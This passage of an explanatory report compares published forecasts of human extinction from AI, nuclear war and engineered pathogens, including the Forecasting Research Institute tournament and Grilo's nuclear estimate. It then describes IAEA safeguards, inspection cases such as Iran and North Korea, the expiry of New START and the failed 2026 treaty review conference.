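| AI | Oxford conference | 2008 | Extinction | 2100 | 5% |
| AI | Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 2120 | 10% |
| AI | Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI | Domain experts | 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |

Ord's estimates cover more outcomes than extinction, so they should be somewhat higher than the others. The difference is small for nuclear war, but his figure for engineered pathogens is more than 300 times the superforecasters', which is far too much for the broader definition to explain. The superforecasters also put less thought into their pathogen estimate. FRI left the question out of the tournament because its funders worried that discussing engineered pathogens could spread dangerous ideas, and asked it only once, in a survey afterwards.

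The range for AI alone is wider than the table shows. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results with FRI, lists published estimates of the risk of extinction from AI as low as 0.0005% by 2120. Ord's 10% for the same date is 20,000 times as high. Carlsmith's 5% by 2070 is also near the top of the range.

The tournament defined extinction as a fall in population below 5,000, which is close to the few thousand people who might be enough to continue the species. Participants also forecast the chance of a catastrophe that would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. Dividing the superforecasters' median for extinction by their median for catastrophe gives a rough estimate of how likely they thought such a catastrophe was to kill nearly everyone.

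| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinctions per catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 1 in 54 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1 in 80 |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 1 in 6 |

Superforecasters thought nuclear war was nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but they thought AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. The AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI was a quarter of their median probability of an AI catastrophe. Both groups apparently thought that an AI system might kill everyone, whereas a war or an epidemic would leave survivors.

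### How the tournament worked

Forecasting contests ordinarily pay people when events prove them right. This doesn't work well for predictions of extinction, because nobody would be alive to be paid if it happened, and few participants would wait until 2100 to be paid if it didn't. For questions beyond 2030, FRI therefore used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a forecast and also guessed what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the most accurate guessers scored highest. FRI paid bonuses to participants who guessed well and also wrote persuasive arguments.

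According to Bridget Williams, who reported the results on biological risks, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part between June and October 2022. In four stages of forecasting, they discussed the questions in teams, wrote up their reasons and revised their forecasts. FRI hoped that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' judgement would produce better forecasts than either alone.

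*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023), the full report on the tournament, describes "minimal convergence of beliefs" between the experts and the superforecasters. After four months of argument, with money for anyone who could persuade the other side, the experts' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes this as puzzling if the participants were patiently weighing evidence, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed. People are freer to do that when the outcome will come too late to show they were wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried the others were.

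The format may have contributed. Former participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* described slow written exchanges with a dozen mostly anonymous users. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, and often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by the time it came.

Recruitment is a bigger obstacle to treating the 3% as the view of AI experts in general. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where extinction is a common concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Just over half of the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters. The nuclear experts' median is based on only 13 people.

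Reciprocal scores seem to support the lower figures. Among the top-scoring fifth of each group, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts, though the expert median comes from only five people. Superforecasters scored higher overall because they were better at predicting each other, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small community who have often discussed forecasts together, so their skill at predicting one another may be weak evidence that they can predict the future.

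The Forecasting Research Institute later tried a smaller, more intensive format with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares these answers with the forecasts. The four AI results below surprised both groups, especially the superforecasters. The first three come from tests of language models in mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts.

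| What happened | Chance superforecasters gave it | Chance domain experts gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The rest of the results don't support the conclusion that the experts are also more likely to be right about extinction. Experts also expected faster progress in climate technology than superforecasters did, and there they were less accurate. They forecast that green hydrogen would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters forecast $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The experts may have expected more change in their own fields, which happened to make their AI forecasts more accurate.

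The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simple rules such as assuming that nothing would change. Those who did well on the short-term questions were about as worried about extinction as those who did badly, so accuracy up to 2025 does not help readers decide whose forecast for 2100 to trust.

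The misses on AI do matter for the disagreement between superforecasters and experts about extinction. Much of that disagreement was about how soon things would happen, which is also what superforecasters misjudged most badly in AI. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply replace all human labour, arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, superforecasters raised their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. On the same assumption, their estimates for extinction by 2200 were 3% and 7%. The experts' estimate was originally about nine times the superforecasters', but it was little more than twice as high when both groups assumed AGI and looked a century further ahead.

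A superforecaster who accepted this would still have no reason to put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 far above 1%. High scores on mathematics tests are evidence that capable systems may arrive early, but they are not evidence about whether such systems would try to kill everyone or could succeed.

### AI researchers and laboratory staff

In the 2023 round of its survey, the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 researchers who had published work on AI, far more people than took part in the tournament. Depending on how the question was worded, between 37.8% and 51.4% of them gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly bad outcome.

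Newspapers sometimes misreport this as half of AI researchers seeing a 10% chance of extinction. Whether the median reached 10% depended on the question's wording, and under the mildest wording most respondents gave a lower figure. The estimates also cover similarly bad outcomes, which could include ones that people survive, such as a permanent loss of control over their future.

Surveys like this also include only people who choose to reply. Researchers who worry about extinction may be more willing to fill out a questionnaire about it, or those who find the subject silly may answer to say so. Even a large number of replies cannot correct for this. Knowing how to build AI systems is also only part of the expertise needed, because the risk of extinction also depends on pathogens, famine and governments.

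On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, accused AI companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and risking human extinction. Klainerman (2026) writes in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that Coxon's posts had more than 170 million views within days, that other Anthropic researchers backed him, and that the company's chief executive called for slower development of the most advanced models. Klainerman does not report a probability or date for extinction with the warning, so it cannot be compared with the forecasts in the table.

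Klainerman, a mathematician, thinks such predictions are irresponsible. He accepts that AI systems now improve parts of themselves, for instance by rewriting the software they use for coding, but says they do so towards goals that people set. He compares this to attempts to make life from simple chemicals, in which scientists can produce many of the components but cannot get them to sustain one another. This is a reasonable objection to predictions of runaway self-improvement, but it has less force against Carlsmith's argument, which does not depend on self-improvement of that kind.

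Staff at AI companies see unreleased systems before anyone else, so their warnings deserve attention. But these warnings are mainly evidence of how fast capabilities are growing. Watching a model improve gives a researcher no special knowledge of whether people on isolated islands would survive an AI catastrophe.

### Starting from similar cases

Forecasters often begin with a reference class, a set of similar past events, and then adjust for what is different. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff applied this method to superhuman AI. His starting estimate for extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on the reference class and how he averaged the cases.

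The highest figures come from treating AI as a new and more intelligent species. Many large animals died out soon after humans reached new continents, 67% of them in the worst case in the analysis. The analysis's average for this class, which includes much milder cases, was 6.7%. If AI instead belongs with other proposed causes of human extinction, such as asteroids and exploding stars, the average is about 0.005%.

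A third comparison is with earlier inventions that seemed threatening. None has caused extinction, so Freitas-Groff applied Jeffreys' rule to them, as one can to the years without a nuclear attack. The result depends on how inventions are counted, and history doesn't determine the right way to count them. With 81 harmless inventions, the rule gives his lowest result, 0.61%. Grouping inventions into a few broad categories leaves fewer cases and gives a higher result, and his highest was 6.3%.

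Critics call the resulting argument "reference-class tennis", because each side can always offer another comparison. Freitas-Groff replies that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that it is useful to see which one a high or low estimate depends on. His reference classes also suggest that AI is much more likely to take over a large share of human resources, for which he got estimates between 5% and 60%, than to kill everyone.

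### A million-fold disagreement about nuclear war

Grilo (2024), in *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?*, argues that the tournament's figures for nuclear war, though low beside those for AI, are far too high. He puts the annual risk of extinction from nuclear war between 2025 and 2050 at 5.93 × 10⁻¹², or about 6 in a trillion. Spread over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.074% comes to about 9.5 in a million a year, which is 1.6 million times Grilo's estimate, and the nuclear experts' figure comes to 12 million times his estimate.

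Grilo first multiplies three probabilities:

0.0131 × 0.0422 × 10⁻⁶ = 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

The first is the chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon in a given year, which he took from the forecasting website Metaculus. This figure is close to what the record since 1945 suggests. The second is the chance that a war that begins this way leaves the world with too little food for everyone, even if people share it equally, waste none and eat livestock feed as well. He estimated this by simulating a million wars, varying the number of weapons, the share aimed at cities and the soot per kiloton. For soot, he combined figures from two opposing groups of climate modellers, which differ by a factor of 68. In his model, the food shortage begins at 84 Tg of soot.

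The third number, one in a million, is the chance that such a famine kills everyone. Grilo then averages the product with a second estimate, 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁴, which he extrapolated from combatant deaths in past wars. He uses the geometric mean (the square root of the two numbers multiplied together), which gives his 6 in a trillion. An ordinary average would have been about 47 times higher.

Most of the gap comes from the third number, the chance that the famine ends in extinction. With Grilo's figures for war and famine, the superforecasters' estimate would require that chance to be one in 58, and the experts' estimate would require about one in eight. Readers who have no view on soot or Metaculus can therefore still judge between the estimates by considering how likely such a famine is to kill everyone.

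One in 58 seems too high for famine alone. The worst published case leaves about a billion people with food, and many of the tournament's participants recognised this. Some called fewer than 5,000 survivors "too far fetched" and pointed to islands, caves and the highlands of Papua New Guinea as refuges. Ten of the 161 respondents gave a probability of zero. Others gave some probability to a war that ruins both the climate and civilisation and is followed by decades of decline. The question would count this outcome if the population fell below 5,000 by 2100. Grilo largely excludes this kind of slow collapse from his estimate because he thinks it unlikely and expects survivors to recover.

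Grilo chose one in a million because a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, so this is roughly the extinction risk a species faces in an ordinary year. Using it here assumes that blocked sunlight and mass starvation make extinction no more likely than usual. For AI, he multiplied the same rate by ten to account for the particular danger. He also cites a guess by Luke Oman, who has modelled nuclear winter, that 150 Tg of soot would carry an extinction risk of 0.001% to 0.01%. That is 10 to 100 times Grilo's number, though Grilo argues that less soot would mean less risk.

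### Can anyone estimate such small probabilities?

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, raised a general difficulty with tiny calculated risks. A calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

If there is a one in 1,000 chance that Grilo's reasoning contains a serious mistake, and the true annual risk would then be one in a million, that possibility alone adds one in a billion to the annual risk. This is about 170 times his estimate of 6 in a trillion. Few arguments about unprecedented events deserve more than 99.9% confidence, so his estimate mostly reflects what his model includes.

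Grilo anticipates this and agrees that people should distrust a model with such a small result, but not so much that they assume every small probability is wrong by many factors of ten. He adds that unknown considerations could as easily lower the risk as raise it. That second reply is weak, because a risk of 6 in a trillion can fall by at most 6 in a trillion, while a mistake in the other direction could make it thousands of times larger.

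His suspicion of the larger numbers has better support. FRI also put its questions to 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 5%. It then asked people from the same sample again, but first showed them examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of death by lightning, and had them answer by filling in the blank in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

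Changing the question's format changed the public's answer by a factor of 750,000, nearly as much as the gap between Grilo and the superforecasters. Neither version shows what these people really believe, because a blank for a percentage encourages whole numbers between 1 and 99, while a list of freak accidents encourages odds of one in millions. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting on its announcement in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among experts, most of whom had already thought about the subject, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still change answers by a factor of 750.

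Forecasters cannot easily fix this with practice. A weather forecaster can check within months whether it rained on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. But if someone correctly gives each of 1,000 separate disasters a 1 in 1,000 chance, there is still a 37% chance that none of them happens, and the record would then not show that this forecast was better than a rival's 1 in a million. Human extinction has never happened, so there are no past cases against which to check forecasts of it.

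The estimates may agree more on the order of the risks than on their size, but only in part. Ord, the superforecasters, the domain experts and Grilo all rated AI as more dangerous than nuclear war. They disagree about engineered pathogens, which Ord rated 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war and the superforecasters rated about a seventh as dangerous. When FRI asked participants to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent such disasters, experts and superforecasters both gave the largest share to AI. When asked to divide $50 billion in a world that had so far spent nothing on prevention, superforecasters in the final survey gave the largest share to nuclear war.

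## Nuclear safeguards and the record of the IAEA

The best-known body that governments fund to help prevent nuclear war is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. It checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not secretly make them, but it has no authority over the weapons that nine countries already have. Some people propose it as a model for overseeing AI.

### Sharing the technology and policing it

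In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that countries share nuclear technology for electricity, medicine and farming, while an international agency made sure nobody used it for weapons. Eighty-one countries approved the agency's statute in 1956, and the agency began work the next year.

The IAEA has always had to promote nuclear energy as well as police it, although the same equipment can serve civilian and military purposes. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges raise that share to a few per cent for power stations, and with further enrichment they can raise it to the roughly 90% suited to a bomb. Reactors also produce plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can separate from used fuel.

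Critics object that an agency that promotes an industry is badly placed to police it, and the United States split its own Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s partly for that reason. But many countries with no interest in inspections join the IAEA for help with cancer treatment or crops, which gives them a reason to support it.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 could keep their arsenals but had to pursue disarmament. The other parties promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material, and in return they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and any party can leave with three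 months' notice.

### Money and inspections

The IAEA has 180 member states and a regular budget of €442.1 million for 2026, according to *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). It allocates €171.4 million to verification, or 39% of the operating part of that budget. It allocates about €127 million to programmes that spread nuclear power, science and technology, and expects another €129 million for technical cooperation, mostly from outside the regular budget. Counting both as promotion, the agency spends more on promotion than on verification.

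Members refused to raise the 2026 budget even to match inflation, although the agency was applying safeguards to a record amount of material. Some members also pay late. In its *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*, the European Union warned of a serious cash shortage because members had not paid €124.2 million of their 2025 contributions, nearly a third of the total.

The IAEA reported that its inspectors carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites in 2024. Its verification budget averages roughly €130,000 a year per site, which has to cover laboratories, equipment and analysis as well as visits.

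### Declarations and material accounting

Safeguards begin when a state declares to the IAEA what nuclear material it has and where the material is kept, and provides the design of each plant. Under a rule called modified Code 3.1, the state must provide the design as soon as it decides to build, so that inspectors can plan their measurement points before construction begins. Inspectors later visit to check that the plant matches the design.

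The operator then keeps accounts of the material, much as a bank does of money, and inspectors check them against their own measurements. At the end of each period they calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg, it should have 600 kg left. If it measures only 540 kg, 60 kg is unaccounted for. Somebody may have taken it, it may be stuck in the pipes, or the measurements may be slightly wrong.

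The IAEA judges such gaps against the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material that could be enough to make a first bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235). Some weapons specialists think these values are too high, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium and a modern design needs less.

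In a large plant, measurement error alone can exceed a significant quantity. Japan designed its Rokkasho reprocessing plant to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. If the measurements are typically off by 1%, a year's accounts could easily be wrong by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

If the errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 80 kg, and inspectors accepted an average of one false alarm every 20 years, they would raise the alarm only when more than about 132 kg appeared to be missing. If someone took 8 kg during the year, the chance of an alarm would rise from 5% to 6%. The chance would reach 95% only if someone took about 263 kg, enough for about 33 bombs by the agency's measure of 8 kg each.

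Checking the accounts every month helps, because 1% of a month's plutonium is less than 7 kg, which is under one significant quantity (8 kg). But a thief could take a little each month, and an instrument that always reads 1% too high would still produce an error of 80 kg over the year. Better instruments would not solve this soon, since even a tenfold improvement would leave a yearly error of one significant quantity.

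### Seals, cameras and visits

Cameras and seals fill this gap because they don't depend on precise measurement. Someone removing 8 kg of plutonium has to take it through a door, a hatch or a pipe, and the agency can put cameras and radiation detectors there. It also seals containers that nobody should open. An intact seal lets inspectors rely on the last measurement instead of weighing everything again.

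Each method covers a weakness in the other. A camera may show that a container moved but not how much plutonium was inside. The accounts give quantities, but a small theft may not show up in them. If the cameras stop or someone breaks the seals, the agency loses what it calls continuity of knowledge, and inspectors have to measure the material again.

Inspectors visit to check records, replace seals, collect recordings and take samples. How often they come depends on how quickly a state could use the material in a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, the agency aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month, according to a November 2025 IAEA report.

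### The search for undeclared material

Checks at declared plants do not reveal plants that a state has never declared. After the first Gulf War exposed Iraq's secret nuclear programme, the IAEA began wiping surfaces in and around nuclear plants with cotton cloths and sending the dust to laboratories. Enrichment releases tiny particles that are hard to clean away, and their composition shows how far the uranium was enriched. Inspectors can use them to detect, for example, 60% enriched uranium at a plant that is supposed to make only 5% fuel.

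The Additional Protocol, which the agency's Board approved in 1997, is voluntary. A state that accepts it must also declare uranium mines, relevant research and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can then visit many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site, but they still cannot search wherever they like.

The table below uses figures from the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) to show how much the IAEA could conclude about each group of states for 2024.

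| Group of states | Number | Conclusion for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Full safeguards and the Additional Protocol | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful use |
| Full safeguards and the Additional Protocol | 61 | Declared material remained in peaceful use; the search for undeclared material continued |
| Full safeguards without the Additional Protocol | 31 | Declared material remained in peaceful use |
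| States with an outdated exemption for small quantities | 15 | None |
| The five nuclear-weapon states in the treaty | 5 | Safeguarded material at ten selected facilities remained in peaceful use, or the state withdrew it as its agreement allows |
| India, Israel and Pakistan | 3 | The items under safeguards remained in peaceful use |

The agency could rule out signs of a secret programme in only 75 of these 190 states. Most of the others have little nuclear industry, so the figure makes the gap look worse than it is. The states with the outdated exemption have declared little or no nuclear material, but the exemption stops inspectors from checking whether this is still true. The Board tightened the exemption's terms in 2005. After waiting two decades for these states to adopt the new version, the IAEA (2025) stopped drawing conclusions about those that had not.

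War can also weaken the assurance that safeguards provide. The European Union noted that the IAEA again could not draw its strongest conclusion about Ukraine for 2025, because conditions outside Ukraine's control kept inspectors from some declared nuclear material. The inspectors found nothing that suggested a weapons programme.

### Referral to the Security Council

If inspectors find a serious breach, the 35-country Board of Governors decides whether the state has failed to comply. The statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to the UN Security Council and General Assembly, but in practice it can delay the report. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) notes that the Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025, put off the report three times and sent it only in September 2026.

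The IAEA cannot impose sanctions or use force. The Security Council can, but it needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States. In 2011 the IAEA's Board reported Syria to the Council over a suspected reactor that Israel had bombed four years earlier, but the Council took no action.

### Iraq, South Africa and North Korea

Iraq joined the treaty in 1969, and during the 1980s inspectors visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year. They checked the material Iraq had declared and found it in order. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on enrichment in other buildings at the site that the inspectors had no right to enter. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq also started a crash programme to turn safeguarded reactor fuel into a single bomb. Inspectors visiting every six months might not have detected this in time.

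The IAEA discovered the extent of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. With those powers, they dismantled the programme during the 1990s, and in March 2003 the agency reported that it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived it. The United States and Britain invaded that month anyway, and their own search later confirmed that Iraq had not restarted the programme.

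South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It had six finished bombs, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. President de Klerk disclosed this only in 1993. IAEA inspectors then had to check whether South Africa had kept a seventh bomb or spare uranium. They went through years of operating records from the enrichment plant, compared its probable output with the uranium they could measure, and interviewed people who had worked on the bombs. They found no sign that anything was missing.

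The IAEA's clearest success was confirming that South Africa had ended its nuclear weapons programme, but South Africa wanted inspectors to believe it and gave them far more access than its agreement required. The case shows that inspectors can confirm a small programme has ended if the government helps them, but it provides little evidence about what they could do if a government resisted.

In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Inspectors took dust samples and measured how much of one form of plutonium had decayed into americium, which shows how long ago the plutonium was separated. The samples pointed to several separations over several years. The IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and in 1993 the agency's Board reported it to the UN Security Council.

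Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium production and let inspectors monitor the freeze. After the agreement collapsed in 2002, North Korea removed the seals and cameras, expelled the inspectors and announced that it was leaving the treaty. It tested its first bomb in 2006 and may now have about 50. The IAEA had detected North Korea's false declaration 14 years before the test, but other governments could not agree on a response that worked. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* still included the goal of being ready to return if North Korea asked.

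### Iran before the attacks

An Iranian opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. Inspectors then found that Iran had hidden nuclear work for many years. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. That December the Council imposed sanctions, which it tightened in 2007, 2008 and 2010, according to *IAEA Referral to UNSC Revives a Two-Decade Dispute as War Complicates Diplomacy* (2026) by NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group.

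Iran agreed in 2015 to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and to accept much closer monitoring in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later went far past the limit. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. This contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities of 25 kg each. The material would need further enrichment to suit an ordinary bomb design, but most of the enrichment work was already done.

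The agency knew this figure to a tenth of a kilogram because its inspectors were visiting Iranian sites almost daily. It knew less about Iran's past, and its inspectors had been asking for years about uranium traces at places Iran had never declared. *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) gives the full assessment that the Board requested. On 12 June 2025 the Board concluded that Iran's failure to explain the traces was a breach. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June.

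### Iran since June 2025

The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety at the end of June 2025, and Iran suspended cooperation by law in July, according to the Persian text of a later agency report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak. In Cairo that September, the two sides agreed on a way to resume inspections. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities by 19 November. The Board passed a resolution on 20 November demanding more information, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over.

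A second war began on 28 February 2026, with further attacks on nuclear sites. In September inspectors spent four days at the Bushehr power station, which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) calls this their only visit since the 2025 strikes. Grossi's statement from November 2025 contradicts that, so the claim is probably true only of the period after the Cairo agreement ended.

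In its latest report, of 13 November 2026, the agency repeated that it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted declared material. It cannot verify the location or condition of the 440.9 kg of Iran's most enriched uranium, or of 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). It believes that more than 200 kg of the most enriched material remains at one site. The agency aims to detect any loss of such material within one month, but by the time of the report inspectors had been unable to check it for 17 months.

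The agency has also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing began, and they still don't know exactly where it is, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). The article rightly notes that a failure to verify is not evidence of diversion. Grossi said in October that he had seen no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild its damaged plants, the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported. That is somewhat reassuring about the known sites, but a few hundred kilograms of uranium could be stored in a small building elsewhere.

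On 9 September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, by 23 votes to three. Russia and China voted against, so the Council is unlikely to take concrete action, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In October Grossi appealed to the Council for immediate access, Al-Monitor reported in *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany were still accusing Iran of "stonewalling", Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

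Iran argues that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it. It says its enemies have used the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes, and attacks did follow agency findings in both wars. It also fears spying, since the US State Department has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. The Board's resolution of June 2026, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, says in response that no state can suspend its safeguards agreement on its own.

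The Board is right about the law, and Iran has withheld far more than the exact layout of bombed buildings. But the practical problem will outlast this dispute, because a government that expects an attack has less reason to tell inspectors where its uranium is, and the attacks on Iran have probably made that fear more common. The attacks wrecked three enrichment plants and ended the measurements that had shown how much uranium Iran had.

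### The arsenals that nobody inspects

Safeguards do not limit existing nuclear weapons. The IAEA visits a few civilian plants in the five recognised nuclear-weapon states but does not count their warheads. Only the United States and Russia had accepted legal limits on strategic weapons, under New START, and that treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Its expiry left these arsenals without a treaty cap for the first time since 1972 (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*, 2026).

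New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed launchers each. It counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry, and did not limit warheads in storage. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and both sides stopped exchanging data. The US government still judged, mainly from satellites and other intelligence, that Russia had stayed close to the warhead limit, though it might have slightly exceeded it in 2024.

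In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to the limits for another year, without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but by the spring of 2026 the United States had not accepted the offer. The Federation of American Scientists estimated how many warheads each country could add to its existing missiles and bombers.

| Where the warheads would go | United States | Russia |
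|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 more | About 400 more |
| Submarine missiles | 400 to 500 more realistically, 800 to 900 at most | 200 to 300 more |
| Bombers | Up to 800 available | Hundreds available |

Loading weapons onto bombers would take days or weeks, onto submarine missiles many months, and onto land-based missiles longer. If both countries loaded as many weapons as they could, their deployed arsenals could nearly double. The federation considers this highly unlikely and expects gradual increases. China, which is building up its arsenal, refuses to discuss limits while the other two have so many more weapons.

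### The failed review conference

The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty meet every five years to review it. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. The immediate cause was a dispute over a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". According to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), the United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused to be named and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities.

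Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that a last attempt to agree only on better procedures also failed because Russia, China and Iran opposed it. It adds that something else might have caused the conference to fail if Iran had not.

The document would have done little about existing arsenals even if everyone had accepted it. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. According to the United Nations, the final draft omitted the first draft's references to a successor to New START, promises not to use nuclear weapons first, and human control of nuclear weapons.

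The Non-Proliferation Treaty remains in force, and the failed review conferences of 2015 and 2022 did not lead any country to leave. But the conference president called a third failure disastrous. The danger he had in mind is that states without nuclear weapons, which accepted inspections partly in exchange for disarmament, may gradually become less willing to accept stricter ones, such as the Additional Protocol, if they see no progress.

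### What the controls have to do with extinction

The IAEA affects the risk of extinction mainly by limiting how many countries could start a nuclear war. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There are nine today. Nine countries make 36 possible pairs of nuclear opponents, while 20 would make 190, though most pairs have no quarrel. Nobody can say how much inspections contributed to keeping the number of nuclear powers down, because alliances, cost and lack of interest also kept many countries from building bombs. But inspections probably helped, since secret programmes are much harder to run when inspectors may find traces of nuclear material.

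A new nuclear state would still be far from able to cause human extinction on its own. Iran's missing uranium could supply about ten bombs, and the smallest war in the Rutgers team's famine study used 100. Ten bombs could kill a great many people, but they would add to the risk of extinction mainly because they might draw larger powers into a war or lead neighbouring countries to build their own.

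Limits on the largest arsenals affect how bad the worst war could be more directly than safeguards do. Under New START, the United States and Russia could together deploy 3,100 warheads by the treaty's count. That is more than the 2,000 in the National Academies' largest scenario but fewer than the 4,400 in the Rutgers team's worst case, so the old limits did not rule out a worldwide famine. If both arsenals nearly doubled, they would exceed 4,400 too. Cuts to a few hundred warheads each would make the worst case impossible.

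Inspectors have no say over whether a country uses its nuclear weapons. The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 occurred in national warning systems, and neither the IAEA nor New START gave outsiders the right to check how those systems worked or how quickly a president had to decide. Measures that give leaders more time could reduce the chance of war without removing any warheads, but each nuclear power would have to adopt them itself or agree on them with its rivals.

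If the nuclear powers ever agreed to very deep cuts, inspectors would face the same measurement problem on a larger scale. In 1996 the US Department of Energy published its accounts for all the plutonium the country had made or acquired since the 1940s, about 111 tonnes, of which 2.8 tonnes were unaccounted for. Most of that is probably waste, residue in pipes and old measurement errors, but it equals 350 significant quantities, and a rival would have to decide whether to believe the explanation.

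## Chemical, biological and radiological controls

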